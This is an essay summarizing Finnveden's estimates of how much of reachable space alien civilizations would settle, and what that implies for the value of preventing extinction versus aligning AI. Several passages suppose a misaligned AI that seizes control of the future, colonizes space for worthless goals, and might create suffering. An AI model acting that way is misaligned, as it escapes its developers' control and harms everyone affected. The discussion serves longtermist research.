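Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) estimates how much of the reachable universe other civilizations would settle. His simulation scattered about 100,000 points through space, let civilizations arise at random, and had them spread at 80 percent of the speed of light. Each region went to the first civilization to reach it.

On average, Earth's descendants claimed 5 percent of reachable space before anyone else. Without them, other civilizations would eventually have settled 64 percent of that space, and the remaining 36 percent would have stayed empty. Under other assumptions about planets and travel, the part others would have settled ranged from about 50 to 80 percent.

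Finnveden writes the expected value of Earth's future in space as

s × p × (v − q × a)

- s is the volume of space that Earth's descendants would get.
- p is the chance that life from Earth survives long enough to settle it.
- v is the value per unit of volume if Earth's descendants hold it.
- a is the value per unit if aliens hold it.
- q is the fraction of the volume that aliens would otherwise have settled.

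Preventing nuclear war or an engineered pandemic makes it more likely that a civilization from Earth will settle space, but the benefit is smaller if aliens would otherwise have used that space well. If they would use it as well as we would, saving humanity is worth only 36 percent as much as it would be if alien settlement had no value. Aligning AI instead improves how the space is used, because Finnveden expects a misaligned AI to colonize space too. The gain from alignment doesn't depend on how well aliens would use the space, since either our descendants or the misaligned AI would settle the same region.

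The formula also implies that a misaligned AI could be worse than extinction, because it could take space that aliens would otherwise settle. In the table, an aligned civilization produces a value of 1 per unit of space, and a misaligned AI produces nothing in the same space. If life on Earth dies out without a successor, aliens settle 64 percent of the space.

| Value of alien settlement | Aligned expansion compared with extinction | Misaligned expansion compared with extinction | Aligned compared with misaligned expansion |
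|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as good as ours | +0.36 | −0.64 | +1 |
| 0.5 | +0.68 | −0.32 | +1 |
| 0, worthless | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1, as bad as ours is good | +1.64 | +0.64 | +1 |

In the first two rows, an AI that destroyed humanity and then itself would do less harm than one that expanded, because aliens could still use most of the space. If aliens would do harm with that space, it would be better for even a worthless AI to take it than to leave it to them.

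Nobody knows which row is right. Finnveden thinks other humans are more likely than aliens to share a human reader's values, although humans and aliens may have some goals in common. The value of alien settlement also depends on how aliens handled their own AI. If half of alien expansions came from misaligned AIs that produced nothing of value, and the other half were as good as ours, the average alien expansion would be worth 0.5 times as much as ours.

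People whose main concern is suffering might expect both human and alien expansion to do more harm than good. Expansion from Earth could still reduce the total harm by keeping worse civilizations out. Finnveden says this would require aliens to be more than 1.4 times as bad as Earth's descendants. That threshold corresponds to a replaceable share of about 70 percent, the figure in his summary. With a share of 64 percent, the threshold is about 1.6.

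By the same formula, a misaligned AI that filled space with machines incapable of suffering would be better than either. But a misaligned AI might create suffering, for example by experimenting on conscious minds, and no one can estimate how likely that is.

### How far replaceability depends on counting observers

Finnveden's figures assume either the self-indication assumption (SIA) or a decision theory that gives more weight to worlds with more copies of us. Someone who accepts neither should put more weight on being alone. For example, they might give equal probability to an empty future, in which nobody else ever arrives, and a crowded one, in which Finnveden's figures are right. Earth's descendants could get all of the reachable space in the empty future but only 5 percent in the crowded one. About 95 percent of the space Earth's descendants could expect to get would then be in the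 empty future, and the replaceable share would fall from 64 percent to about 3 percent.

A commenter who had written with Bostrom about observer-counting doubted Finnveden's specific numbers. The commenter wrote that the general approach was compatible with most of the value lying in scenarios where we hardly overlap with aliens. Finnveden agreed that the rate at which civilizations arise was very uncertain, but still thought aliens would occupy between 30 and 95 percent of the space in our absence. He was less sure whether travel between galaxies is possible, or whether life might have become common suddenly and late.

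The calculation also assumes that twice as much space is always twice as valuable. Someone who thinks a few flourishing galaxies would be nearly as good as a billion should care less about who gets the rest. On that view, losing our galaxies would matter less if aliens already have flourishing ones. If we are alone, keeping the first few would matter most, and a misaligned AI could take those as easily as the others.

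### Designing AI for meetings with other civilizations

If other expanders exist, their borders will eventually meet ours. Finnveden notes that the replaceable 64 percent of our space is the part that others might want to fight over when they arrive. Whether they would fight depends partly on whether attack is easier than defense. Anders Sandberg has suggested that defenders might be able to destroy everything an attacker wanted, which would remove the reason to attack. The civilizations might also trade. For example, if another civilization ran experiments on minds without regard for their suffering, Earth's descendants might pay it to use something like an anesthetic.

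In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Cook argues that these possibilities matter mainly for the design of artificial general intelligence. He expects humanity to hand control of the future to such an AI, deliberately or by accident, and the other expanding civilizations are presumably under AI control as well. Some features of the AI may become permanent, including its values, how it makes decisions and the commitments it makes. Designers could therefore try to make it less likely to end up in a destructive conflict.

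Designing an AI to avoid wars and not carry out threats might help even if its developers failed to give it the values they wanted. An AI with worthless goals would do less damage with these features than without them. The same features might also prevent conflict between AIs on Earth, which is a much nearer concern than a meeting with aliens.

Cook himself doubts that present choices can affect events so far ahead. Humanity's descendants will probably not observe another expanding civilization for hundreds of millions of years, and by then their technology should be mature. For an AI's commitment to have an even chance of lasting 500 million years, the chance of the AI abandoning it in any given year could be no more than about one in 700 million. An AI that checks its copies for errors might manage this, but it would also have 500 million years to work out for itself how to avoid a war.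 The original design would then matter only where the AI could not revise it, and any mistake there would be permanent.
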